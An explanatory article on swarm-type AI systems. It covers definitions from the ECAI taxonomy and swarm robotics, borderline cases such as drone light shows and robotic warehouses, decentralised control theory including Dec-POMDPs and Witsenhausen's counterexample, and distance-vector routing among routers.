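# Swarm-type AI systems: how networks of routers and groups of drones sense, act and coordinate without a central controller

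## What makes an AI system a swarm and not a single agent?

The behaviour of a swarm-type AI system, or swarm, results from many independent units coordinating through cooperation or competition. Each unit senses and acts in its own location. Ant colonies, fish schools and bird flocks are the natural models. Standard engineered examples include the routers that pass traffic across a computer network and groups of drones that search an area together. A centralised agent, however large, brings its observations together and chooses its actions in one place.

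In AI, an agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts in it. A robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent because it reads its sensors and turns its wheels. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on the information it has. An engineer can write the policy by hand (for example, "after hitting something, back up and turn"), or the agent can learn it. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The vacuum cleaner might gain a point for each patch of dirt it picks up and lose one for each collision.

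Before sending a web page or a video, a computer splits it into packets, which are small blocks of data that each carry a destination address. A router receives packets on one link and sends each of them out on another, towards its destination. A packet usually passes through several routers, and each router chooses only the next step. People judge the network by its overall performance, such as average delivery time, which no single router's choice determines.

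### Ten kinds of AI system

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues classified AI systems to find out which kinds safety researchers study. The definition of a swarm given above follows their classification, which they presented in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020) at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). They distinguished artefacts from techniques. An artefact is a conception of what an AI system is, such as a personal assistant, and a technique is a method for building one, such as reinforcement learning. The two are often confused. For example, a program that simulates an ant colony on one computer to schedule trains uses a technique borrowed from swarms, but the artefact is a scheduler, not a swarm.

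Their ten artefacts are these:

| Kind | What the system does | Interface with the environment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Perceives an environment and acts in it | Sensors and actuators | Self-driving car, robotic cleaner |
| Estimator | Turns an input into an estimate | Digital objects | Face recognition, medical diagnosis |
| Provider | Waits for requests in a set format and answers them | Commands and objects | Translation service |
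| Dialoguer | Holds a conversation | Language | Virtual tutor, sales chatbot |
| Creator | Makes new things from patterns, constraints or examples | Specifications or examples | Generator of artificial faces |
| Extractor | Searches a store of knowledge | Conditions and objects | Expert system, web search engine |
| Organism | Exploits its surroundings to survive, mutate and reproduce | Resources | Computer worm |
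| Optimiser | Finds the best combination under constraints | Constraints and objects | Train scheduler |
| Swarm | Coordinates independent units through cooperation or competition | Sensors, actuators and communication | Network router, drone swarm, robotic warehouse |
| Extender | Adds to the abilities of another system, often a person | Commands, sensors and responses | Brain implant, memory aid |

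Besides the interface, the classification records a system's dynamics and its location of integration. The dynamics are interactive if the system and its environment keep exchanging signals, and functional if the system maps an input to an output. The location of integration is where the system makes contact with its environment, and it can be centralised, distributed or coupled. The 2020 paper does not explain "coupled", but its categories build on earlier work. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) describes systems so entangled with a human user, or with other machines, that it is hard to say where they start and end.

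In this scheme, agents and swarms both sense and act interactively, but an agent's integration is centralised, while a swarm's is distributed across its units. The text of the 2020 paper gives this as the only difference, although its table also adds communication to the swarm's interface. That addition deserves more attention than it gets, because a unit in a swarm acts partly on messages from other units, which can arrive late, go missing or be false.

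A multidisciplinary group of experts drew up the list using a procedure based on the Delphi method, in which experts propose answers separately and then revise them over several rounds until they converge. Members brainstormed candidates from AI textbooks and known characteristics of AI systems, with instructions to keep overlap small and to ignore how a system achieves its function. They then clustered the results. Another group might have set different boundaries between the items, and the paper reports overlaps and borderline cases.

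### What swarm robotics asks for

Roboticists were defining swarms well before 2020, and more narrowly. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, described the field as the study of how to design large numbers of fairly simple physical agents so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from local interactions. He added five criteria:

- The robots are autonomous and can act physically on the world.
- There are many of them, or the method would work for many. Şahin thought most people would accept 10 to 20 as a swarm.
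- They fall into a few large groups of identical robots. Most robot football teams fail here, because somebody outside the team gives each player a role before the match.
- Each robot is incapable or inefficient at the task on its own.
- Sensing and communication are local. A global channel may load the same program onto every robot, but the robots may not coordinate through it.

Şahin intended these criteria to measure the degree to which a system is a swarm, and warned against using them as a checklist. Later authors have mostly preferred shorter definitions. *Swarm-Enabling Technology for Multi-Robot Systems* (2017) uses one from a 2013 review by Brambilla and colleagues, which describes autonomous robots that sense and communicate locally, have no central control or global information, and carry out a collective action in a possibly unknown environment. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors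 for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) applied the same review's criteria to small robots on open water. Those robots could sense and communicate over at most 40 metres, but the group could spread across more than 200 metres, too far for direct contact between robots at opposite edges.

The ECAI definition is looser on nearly every point. It sets no minimum number of units, doesn't require them to be similar and leaves out scaling. It allows competition, whereas the 2013 criteria require the robots to cooperate on a task. It also doesn't require units to have bodies. Şahin excluded sensor networks from swarm robotics because their elements cannot act physically. Routers only move data, so they fall outside swarm robotics for the same reason, but they are the first example in the ECAI list. A discussion of both routers and drones therefore needs the broader definition.

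The ECAI definition depends mainly on the word "independent", which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave undefined. A workable reading is that a unit is independent if it chooses its own actions based on its own inputs. This excludes units that only carry out instructions from a central controller, a single component that collects information from all units and tells each what to do.

Scalability and robustness are better left out of the definition of a swarm. Şahin lists both, along with flexibility, as motivations for building swarms. Other writers make them part of the definition, and one common version requires a robot swarm to be highly redundant. If a system must survive the loss of units to count as a swarm, then "swarms are robust" is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

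### Four borderline cases

In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) report that professions disagree about whether a light show in which several hundred drones form a picture of a bird is a swarm. Engineers tend to say it is because the coordination succeeds, while biologists and psychologists say it isn't because they look at the process that produced the picture. Vega and Nowzari list six conditions for a swarm: several agents, similar agents, a recognisable group behaviour, agency, local interactions, and decentralisation without a leader. A flock of starlings meets all six, but the light show lacks agency and decentralisation.

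They make the underlying point with six agents moving round a circle. Write $p_i$ for the position of agent $i$, $\dot{p}_i$ for its rate of change, $u_i$ for the agent's own control action and $t$ for time. If the agents follow a script, the motion has the form

$$\dot{p}_i = f_i(p_i, u_i, t).$$

Nothing about the other agents appears on the right-hand side. Push one agent off course and the other five carry on as before. If the agents respond to one another, the form is

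$$\dot{p}_i = f_i(P, u_i, t),$$

where $P$ stands for the positions of all of them. Now a push to one agent can change the paths of the rest.

Agents that respond to one another can form a pattern by following a very simple policy. In one example, each agent has a sensor that reports only whether another agent is inside a cone in front of it. The agent turns one way at its maximum rate if the sensor detects another agent, and the other way at the same rate if it doesn't. Under suitable conditions, the group settles into a rotating circle. This is emergent behaviour, a pattern of the whole group that isn't specified in any agent's rules. Painted ducks on a merry-go-round trace the same circle, so somebody who sees only the paths cannot tell the two apart. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) likewise distinguishes collective behaviour that comes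 from self-organisation from collective behaviour that comes from central control or explicitly programmed rules.

So a scripted light show is not a swarm on either definition. Each drone may correct for wind by itself, but a designer chose its target position before take-off. Military writers make a similar distinction. *Factors Determining a Drone Swarm Employment in Military Operations* (Zieliński, 2021) describes drones as mass use, not a swarm, when operators coordinate them in real time or program them in advance and the drones do not communicate with each other. The thirteen drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, guided by satellite navigation, therefore do not qualify as a swarm by their number alone.

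Robotic warehouses are harder to classify, because experts disagree about them. The ECAI list gives the robotic warehouse as an example of a swarm. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) classes warehouses in which a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots as centralised multi-robot systems. The second classification is more convincing, because the planner chooses where the robots go, even though they have their own wheels and sensors. A warehouse whose robots settled right of way among themselves would be more like a swarm.

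One building can also be both a swarm and a single agent. Zhou and Hunt argue that swarming is a mode that a system enters and leaves. In their example, a local jam sharply increases the number of calculations the planner must do, so the robots in the congested sector switch to simple rules (head for the goal, keep away from neighbours) while the planner keeps running the rest of the floor. They simulated a controller that could use an optimal central planner, a greedy central planner that needs less computation, or local rules only. As the number of robots grew, the controller dropped the optimal planner once that planner completed fewer than 80% of its batches of tasks in time, and abandoned central planning once the greedy planner completed fewer than half. The simulation drew run times and costs from distributions fitted to earlier benchmark runs, and no robots moved. The results are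 reasonable evidence that the switching rule does not flip rapidly between modes, but they don't show what happens on a real floor while only some robots have switched, a period Zhou and Hunt call a "window of vulnerability".

A single controller with a thousand sensors is a centralised agent, though people can mistake it for a swarm. Suppose a building has a thousand thermometers, all wired to one computer that runs the heating. The equipment is spread out, but the computer makes every decision, and this would still be true if it also set a thousand valves. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes centralised robot fleets in the same terms, with one controller that oversees the whole fleet and has to communicate with every robot. Plenty of ordinary software also runs across many machines. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that cloud computing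 has distributed the hardware, data and computation of many AI systems. A swarm needs distributed integration in a stricter sense, with each unit both sensing and acting locally. The heating would be closer to a swarm if every room had a thermostat with its own policy and the thermostats adjusted to one another.

Whether a system is a single agent or a swarm can depend on where the observer draws the boundary. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that one can treat a self-driving car as a single agent, or the whole traffic system as a swarm of interacting agents, and that the risks look different in each case. Vega and Nowzari generalize this by treating the number of agents as a function $N(\Psi, \Gamma)$ of the observer's scope $\Psi$ (which components fall inside the boundary) and resolution $\Gamma$ (the finest difference the observer can make out). A boundary around one car contains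 one agent, whose designers worry about whether it brakes in time. At a junction with forty cars, there are forty agents competing for road space while keeping to shared rules, and the worry may be that individually cautious cars block each other. Roboticists would hesitate to call this a swarm because the cars have no common task, but it fits the ECAI definition, which allows competition.

### How much safety research looks at swarms

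Once they had the ten artefacts, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues searched AI Topics, an archive of documents about AI run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It held about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, of which some 11,000 were research papers and most of the others came from the media. Filtering for more than a hundred safety-related terms left about 21,000 documents, of which only about 1,500 were research papers.

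Swarms were a small part of AI research. By the end of the period, estimators, agents, optimisers, extractors and creators accounted for about 90% of all mentions, and swarms and four other kinds shared the rest. The group then counted how often each artefact appeared in the safety papers together with each of 22 categories of safety issue, including adversarial attacks, interpretability and the ability to switch a system off. Agents were linked to by far the widest range of issues.

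From shifts among techniques, the group also inferred that serious attention to the safety of a kind of AI lags its popularity by roughly five years. For example, extractors, which include expert systems, dominated AI research in the late 1980s and became prominent in safety research in the early 1990s. Agents rose in AI research in the late 1990s and peaked in safety research in the early 2000s. A few peaks in smoothed curves are weak evidence for a general rule, and the sample of safety papers from the early decades was small.

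Another limit is that the search matched strings of text in titles, abstracts and metadata, so it counted papers that mentioned a topic whether or not they studied it. It could easily put a study of drone swarms that calls each drone an "agent" in the wrong category, and it would miss work on network protocols that never uses the vocabulary of AI safety. The archive may also miss some of the places where safety researchers publish, as the paper acknowledges. The trends stop in 2017 and the map of safety issues in 2018, before fleets of language-model agents existed. The count is therefore decent evidence that safety researchers of that period thought mainly in terms of single agents, but it doesn't measure how much attention swarms get now.

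### More robust but harder to control

The best-known claim about the safety of swarms appears in a short passage on distribution in the 2019 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They write that distribution and redundancy are common ways to make a system robust, and that swarm intelligence and swarm robotics are "often claimed to be more robust", with the trade-off that they are less controllable than centralised systems. They cite a 1999 book by Bonabeau and others, *Swarm Intelligence*, for the claim about robustness, but give no source for the claim about control. They are reporting a common opinion, which they did not set out to test.

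Şahin gives the fullest argument that swarms are robust, meaning that they keep operating, perhaps less well, when individuals fail or the environment disturbs them. He offers four reasons to expect this: another unit can take over from a lost one, no part of the swarm is essential to coordination, simple units break less often than complex ones, and many sensors together pick out a signal from noise better than a few. Only the second reason separates a swarm from a centrally controlled fleet, which can also have spare robots, simple robots and many sensors, but which stops working if its controller fails.

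The literature is inconsistent about what it compares swarms with. In *Swarm Robotics*, Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2021) describe the field's aim as building systems that are more robust, fault-tolerant and flexible than single robots, which is an easier test than beating a well-run centralised fleet. The aquatic robot work showed that a swarm could tolerate losing robots during a monitoring task, but not how a centrally controlled group would have coped. Centralised control may handle other disturbances better. Zieliński points out that a drone swarm depends on continuous communication between its members, so jamming can stop it from working as a coherent whole.

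Even within the field, researchers have disagreed about how strongly to state the claim. IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, published an encyclopedia article on swarm robotics together with its reviewer's comments. The reviewer wanted it to say that swarm principles "may" bring fault tolerance and the other benefits. The article kept "promote", on the ground that engineers follow these principles precisely to get those benefits. That is a fair account of what the engineers intend, but no one can assume that a given swarm has the benefits, so "may" is the better word for describing one.

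The complaint that swarms are "less controllable" can mean at least two things. The IRIDIA article lists the lack of effective ways for a human operator to interact with a swarm among the possible reasons why nobody had yet put swarms to practical use. Zhou and Hunt are concerned that engineers can check a central planner against a formal specification, but emergent behaviour is hard to certify this way. A swarm can have one problem without the other. For example, a broadcast stop signal might ground every drone within seconds, even if nobody could have predicted the pattern they were flying.

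## What changes when no unit sees the whole?

Choosing policies for a swarm's units can be hard because each policy can use only local information, meaning what that unit can observe or has been told, while people judge the swarm by a global objective such as average delivery time or area searched. The designer needs several policies that work well together even though no unit has all the system's observations, whereas a centralised agent needs a single policy that draws on all of them.

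### From one agent to several units

The standard model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward at each step. It assumes that the agent observes the state exactly, which is rare in practice. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Applications of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Future Internet* that a router can observe the traffic on its own links but not the flow across the network. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for this by adding observations, which are clues to the state, and the agent has to act on those it has received so far.

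Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) extended the POMDP to $m$ units in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Their model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

| Part | Single agent (POMDP) | $m$ units (Dec-POMDP) |
|---|---|---|
| States | One set $S$ | One set $S$ |
| Actions | One set | One set for each unit |
| Transitions | $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$, so the next state depends on every unit's action |
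| Observations | One set, with probabilities $O(o \mid a, s')$ | One set for each unit, with joint probabilities $O(o_1, \dots, o_m \mid a_1, \dots, a_m, s')$ |
| Reward | $R(s, a)$ | One shared reward, $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ |
| Policy | Turns the agent's past observations into an action | One for each unit, which turns that unit's own past observations into its own action |

The aim is to maximise the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. With one unit, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

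Suppose two drones are searching a wooded valley for a lost walker. The state consists of the positions of the walker and both drones. Each drone's actions are the directions it can fly, and its observations come from its own camera. Both receive the same reward when either finds the walker, so they have no reason to compete. But whether the northern drone should check a clearing depends on whether the southern drone has already looked there, which the northern drone's camera doesn't show.

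### Why planning for two is harder than planning for one

A single agent can summarise its past observations as a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and plan from that belief without keeping the observations. The northern drone can form a belief about the walker, but that isn't enough to choose its best action, which also depends on what the southern drone is about to do. The southern drone's action depends in turn on images the northern drone has never received. The planner therefore has to choose the two policies together, specifying an action for every series of observations that either drone might make.

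The number of policy pairs grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each of two drones receives one of two observations at each step and then takes one of two actions. Over three steps there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 observation histories, so each drone has $2^{14}$ = 16,384 policies, which makes about 268 million pairs. Over five steps there are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ pairs. A single agent's policies multiply in the same way, but the agent can plan with beliefs instead of searching through the policies one by one.

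Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method avoids this difficulty in every case. They studied the yes-or-no question of whether any set of policies has an expected total reward of at least $K$. For two or more units and a horizon shorter than the number of states, this problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). For problems in this class, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, which grows roughly like $2^n$ with the size $n$ of the problem.

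Therefore, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$). In the worst case, any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time, which grows like $2^{2^n}$, although this depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes. Algorithms can solve an MDP in polynomial time, while exact algorithms for a POMDP take exponential time.

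The proof starts from a puzzle in which a square grid must be filled with tiles, but only certain tiles may sit next to each other. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each unit. Each unit names a tile for its cell without knowing which cell the other received, and both lose a point if their answers clash, for example if they name different tiles for the same cell. They can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same complete, valid tiling, so finding a perfect pair of policies means solving the whole puzzle. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the environment needs only 40 steps to reveal the two positions, but the tiling must cover more than a million cells.

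Bernstein and colleagues show that with three or more units, the problem is just as hard when the units' combined observations reveal the state exactly. In their proof, a third unit sees everything but cannot influence events or tell the others what it sees, so the units that make the decisions still lack the information they need.

These worst-case results show that some Dec-POMDPs are extremely hard to solve exactly, but the tiling puzzle isn't a realistic swarm task. The results don't show that a typical search by two drones is hard, or that a swarm with reasonable policies will perform badly. Some restricted problems are much easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is NP-complete if the units' joint observations reveal the state and no unit's actions affect another's movements or observations. NP-complete problems can still be hard, but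 a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Drones that photograph separate fields come close to meeting these conditions.

When a task has no fixed end, no algorithm can find the exact best policies in every case, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method for finding policies within any chosen margin of the best, using finite time and memory. This may still take far too long for a large swarm, so designers often settle for hand-written rules or learned policies that nobody has shown to be optimal.

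### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Local information also changes what a good policy looks like. The classic demonstration is a small problem that the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. It has two units, called controllers, and each acts once.

Two controllers have to move a trolley to a mark on a track. The first measures the trolley's position exactly but is penalized for pushing it. The second can move the trolley without penalty but has only a noisy measurement of its position. They cannot send each other messages.

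The trolley starts at a distance $x_0$ from the mark, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The rest follows from

$$x_1 = x_0 + u_1, \qquad y = x_1 + v, \qquad x_2 = x_1 - u_2.$$

The first controller chooses the push $u_1$ after seeing $x_0$. The second sees only $y$, which is the new position $x_1$ plus noise $v$ with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses the move $u_2$. The trolley ends at $x_2$. The two controllers share one expected cost,

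$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[k^2 u_1^2 + x_2^2\right],$$

where $k$ sets the price of pushing. Most researchers use $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. At those values, a push of five units costs 1, and so does finishing one unit away from the mark.

When the controllers share all their information, the cost is 0. The first does nothing, and the second uses the trolley's exact position to move it to the mark at no cost.

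Without shared information, the obvious thing to try is a pair of linear rules, in which each controller moves the trolley by a fixed proportion of the distance it observes. A single central controller can do no better than a linear rule in problems with linear motion, squared costs and normally distributed noise. As Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2016), in *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems*, recount, researchers naturally expected the same to hold for two controllers with different information. If the first controller leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of the original distance and the second makes the best response, the cost is

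$$J(\alpha) = k^2\sigma^2(1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}.$$

Leaving the trolley alone ($\alpha = 1$) gives a cost of 25/26, or about 0.962. Pushing it all the way to the mark ($\alpha = 0$) gives a cost of 1. The best linear rules leave either about 96% or about 4% of the distance, and both give a cost of 0.96, so the first controller gains almost nothing from its perfect view under a linear rule.

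Witsenhausen's rule does much better. The first controller pushes the trolley to +5 if it starts on the positive side of the mark and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. A trolley at 7 moves back by 2, but a trolley at 1 moves out to 5. These pushes help the second controller, which now has to distinguish only two positions, ten units apart. With this much noise, it would pick the wrong one about three times in ten million. The pushes add $k^2\sigma^2(2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi})$, or about 0.4042, to the total cost, and the second controller's errors add only about 0.00002.

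Later rules use more positions. The trolley then needs less pushing, because there is usually a position close to where it starts, but positions that are closer together are harder to tell apart. Mehmetoglu and colleagues started with randomised rules and gradually removed the randomness, arriving at a staircase with five slightly sloping steps on each side of the mark, with a cost of 0.16692. Tseng, in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, reached a slightly lower cost of 0.166897 with rules he describes as very close to the best known.

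| What the controllers do ($k = 0.2$, $\sigma = 5$) | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Share all information | 0 |
| Use the best linear rules | 0.96 |
| Use Witsenhausen's two positions | 0.4043 |
| Use the best staircase from Tseng's search | 0.1669 |

Nobody has shown that 0.1669 is the minimum. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) reports that the lowest known cost, about 0.167, is 12.5 times a proven lower bound, though the paper describes that bound as quite loose. Several different search methods have reached costs near 0.167, which suggests but does not prove that little improvement is possible.

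Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve a problem with several stages, works backwards from the last decision. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) explain in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* that it fails here because the second controller doesn't have the first one's observation. They distinguish a globally optimal pair of rules from a "person-by-person" optimal pair, in which neither controller can lower the cost by changing its own rule alone. The best linear rules are person-by-person optimal, because each controller's best reply to a linear rule is also linear. Two units that took turns improving their own rules could therefore stay at a cost of 0.96, even though changing both rules together would cut it by more than half.

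How much does the result depend on the chosen numbers? Quite a lot. At $k = 0.63$, where pushing is about ten times as expensive, Mehmetoglu and colleagues found a cost of 0.844 against 0.961 for the best linear rules, a much smaller gain. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, give a proof of exactly where linear rules stop being the best. If $\sigma$ is at most ½, they are always optimal. For larger values, they are optimal only when $k$ is at least

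$$k_c = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad \text{where } q \text{ solves } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1 \text{ and } 0 < q < 1.$$

For $\sigma = 5$ this gives a threshold of about 1.98, far above the usual 0.2. Lu and Li also directly compared linear and nonlinear rules at 192 combinations of $k$ and $\sigma$. They found 39 improvements on the best linear rules, all on the predicted side of the boundary. They also proved that, on that side, no optimal first rule is made of finitely many straight pieces, although such rules can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The preprint is from October 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check the proof.

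### Leaving information in the environment

In Witsenhausen's rule, the second controller can infer which of two cases it faces from the trolley's position after the push, because its own rule assumes that the trolley will be at +5 or −5. An action in a swarm can therefore both change the environment and inform another unit. Almost the entire cost of 0.40 comes from making the trolley's position easy to read.

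Social insects coordinate in a similar way. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for coordination through traces that animals leave in their environment. He was studying termites, which tend to add building material where other termites have put some, so the unfinished nest guides the next piece of work. Ants lay a chemical trail on the way back from food, other ants follow and strengthen it, and an unused trail evaporates. Some routing algorithms copy the ants with digital trails.

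The termites are the closer parallel to Witsenhausen's problem because the nest, like the trolley, is both the product and the signal, whereas an ant's trail is a separate mark that serves only as a signal. In both cases, no insect has to meet another or have a map of the colony's work.

A trace can mislead units once it is out of date. An ant trail keeps attracting ants after the food has run out, until the trail fades. A trace also helps only units that come close enough to sense it and have a policy that responds to it correctly. A drone flying along one side of a valley could lead a second drone to search the other side, but only if the second drone can see the first and its policy is to search elsewhere when it does.

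### What messages can and cannot restore

Units that each have only local information can address this directly by exchanging messages. If every unit could send all its observations to every other unit, instantly and without loss, they would all have the same information and could act as one agent with many bodies. The Dec-POMDP would then become an ordinary POMDP, although one with a very large set of joint actions.

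Even a noisy channel can help a great deal. Mehmetoglu and colleagues studied a version of Witsenhausen's problem in which the second controller also receives a noisy signal about the trolley's starting position. They limited the signal's strength but didn't count it in the cost. The weakest signal they tried cut the best known cost from 0.167 to 0.079, and the strongest cut it to 0.012. With linear rules, the cost was 0.203 even with the strongest signal, which is worse than the 0.167 a good staircase rule achieves with no signal.

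Delay makes information out of date. If a drone flies at 15 metres per second, a report of its position that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by 3 metres. Delay also affects which mathematical methods work. Telsang and colleagues note that theorists have solved problems in which units share information one step late, but that longer delays remain a challenge.

Lu and Li cite a result by Ho and Chu that, for this kind of cost and noise, linear rules are optimal again if the information is "partially nested". This means that whenever one unit's action can affect what another observes, the second unit also has the information on which the first acted. A perfect message would meet this condition if it arrived before the action's effects. Witsenhausen's problem doesn't meet it, because the first controller's push affects what the second observes, but the second lacks the information on which the first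 acted.

Limited bandwidth forces units to send summaries. If each of 10 units reports separately to every other, one round takes 90 messages, and with 100 units it takes 9,900. Broadcasting reduces the count, but the units still share a radio channel. Sending also takes time and energy. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box, which may do better to communicate only occasionally because communicating uses time they could spend pushing. The designer then still has to decide how each robot should act on partial information between messages.

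When any message can be lost, a unit can't be sure what the others know. Suppose two drones must enter a narrow gap one after the other, and one sends "I will go first". If no reply comes, either the message or the reply may have been lost. If the first drone confirms a reply, that confirmation can also be lost, so no fixed number of confirmations makes both drones certain that they agree. Each drone needs a safe default for when it hears nothing, such as waiting outside the gap.

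### Training together, acting apart

Designers often have far more information before a swarm starts work than its units will have later. In a simulator, they can record every position, observation and action. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses information from the whole swarm to train the units' policies, but each finished policy uses only the information available to its own unit. One common arrangement trains a separate program, called a critic, alongside the policies. The critic receives the full state and every unit's action, and estimates how good the combined actions were. Training uses these estimates to adjust the policies, and the units then operate without the critic.

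Training units separately is harder because each unit's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Li and colleagues found that most of the networking studies in their survey use centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). They add that CTDE reduces communication during operation, since units don't need to exchange information before acting.

In *Packet Routing with Graph Attention Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Fu and Chen (2021) describe a simple system in which all routers send their experience to a central controller, which trains one neural network and sends a copy back to each router. Each router then decides on its own where to send each packet next. Mai and colleagues warn that collecting this experience can use a lot of communication. Busy routers also contribute more experience, so the shared policy may suit them better than quiet ones.

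Joint training can teach units a convention, such as the two positions in Witsenhausen's rule, that neither controller would find by adjusting its own linear rule. But it cannot give a unit an observation that the unit lacks when it needs to act. A convention can also break if an update makes half the drones pass on the left while the rest still pass on the right. The combination may then be dangerous even if each policy is sensible on its own.

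### When to decide centrally

A central controller that received every unit's observations instantly, computed instantly and never failed would do at least as well as a swarm. It could always give each unit the instruction that the unit's own policy would have produced, and it could sometimes find a better one. Any advantage of local decisions must therefore come from the time and bandwidth needed to collect information centrally, the computing needed to use it, and the damage if the controller or its links fail.

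A central controller can respond in time only if

$$t_{\text{collect}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{send}} < t_{\text{change}},$$

where the terms on the left are the times it takes to gather the observations, work out the instructions and deliver them, and $t_{\text{change}}$ is how long the situation stays much the same. The central computer that heats a building through a thousand thermometers passes this test easily, because a room takes minutes to warm up and a delay of a second does no harm. Now take two drones flying straight at each other at 10 metres per second each, which detect each other at 15 metres. They have 0.75 seconds before they collide. A controller that needs a full second to respond is useless here, even if it would have found the ideal route for both. A rule on board each drone that says "turn right" is crude, but it can act in time.

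Computing time often grows faster than the swarm. Mai and colleagues describe routing in which a central controller observes every router and calculates the best next step for every packet. It can deliver packets much faster than a fixed rule that always takes the route with the fewest links, because it takes queues into account. That doesn't show it would beat routers that adapt to the queues around them, since the fixed rule ignores congestion. The calculation grows exponentially with the size of the network, so Mai and colleagues consider this method suitable only for small networks. Zhou and Hunt's simulated warehouse ran into the same limit.

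Central decisions therefore suit small groups with reliable links and slow-changing tasks, especially if one unit's best action depends heavily on what the others do. Local decisions suit large groups, fast events and poor links, if simple rules work well enough. Many systems need both. Every few minutes, a central planner can assign each drone an area to search, while the drones avoid collisions on their own. If the link to the planner fails, the drones can keep searching their current areas, but they can take over a crashed drone's area only if they have a way to reassign it among themselves.

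## How do routers direct traffic without a central controller?

A router chooses a packet's next step by looking up the packet's destination in its routing table, which lists the link to use for each destination. It is harder to fill in the tables so that the routers' separate choices form a path.

Routers direct traffic by following protocols, which are fixed rules for exchanging messages and acting on them. The entries in a router's table change as links fail and recover, but engineers wrote the rule that produces them, and it doesn't change in response to rewards. Ordinary routing protocols are therefore distributed control, not learning systems. By contrast, *MAMRL* (Sun, Kiran and Ren, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train simulated routers to choose the next step.

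### Distance-vector routing

In distance-vector routing, no router has a map. Each one keeps an estimate of its distance to every destination, regularly sends its list of estimates to its neighbours, and updates its own list from theirs:

$$D_x(d) = \min_{y}\,\big[\,c(x,y) + D_y(d)\,\big].$$

Here $D_x(d)$ is router $x$'s estimated distance to destination $d$, $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the link from $x$ to its neighbour $y$, and the minimum runs over all of $x$'s neighbours. Router $x$ then sends packets for $d$ to the neighbour that gave the minimum.

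Take four routers in a ring. The links A–B, B–C and C–D cost 1 each, and the link A–D is slow and costs 10. If all the routers exchange lists once per round, their estimated distances to D develop like this:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 10 | ∞ | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Nothing changes in round 4. A now sends its packets for D through B and C, although it has no record of the C–D link.

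When the link between C and D fails, C looks for another route and finds that B last reported a distance of 2 to D. That route ran through C itself, but C can't tell this from the number alone, so it adds 1 and sets its own estimate to 3. In the next round B raises its estimate because C's has risen, and then C raises its own again.

| Rounds after the cut | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
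| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

A switches to its slow direct link only in round 9, when the estimated distance of the false route exceeds 10. Until then, packets for D go back and forth between B and its neighbours. Without the link A–D, the estimates would rise forever, a problem engineers call counting to infinity. The Routing Information Protocol, a simple standard for small networks, stops the count by treating a distance of 16 as unreachable. Routers can also avoid reporting a route back to the neighbour they use for it. This would cut the eleven rounds to five here, but outdated reports can still circulate around a loop of three or more routers.

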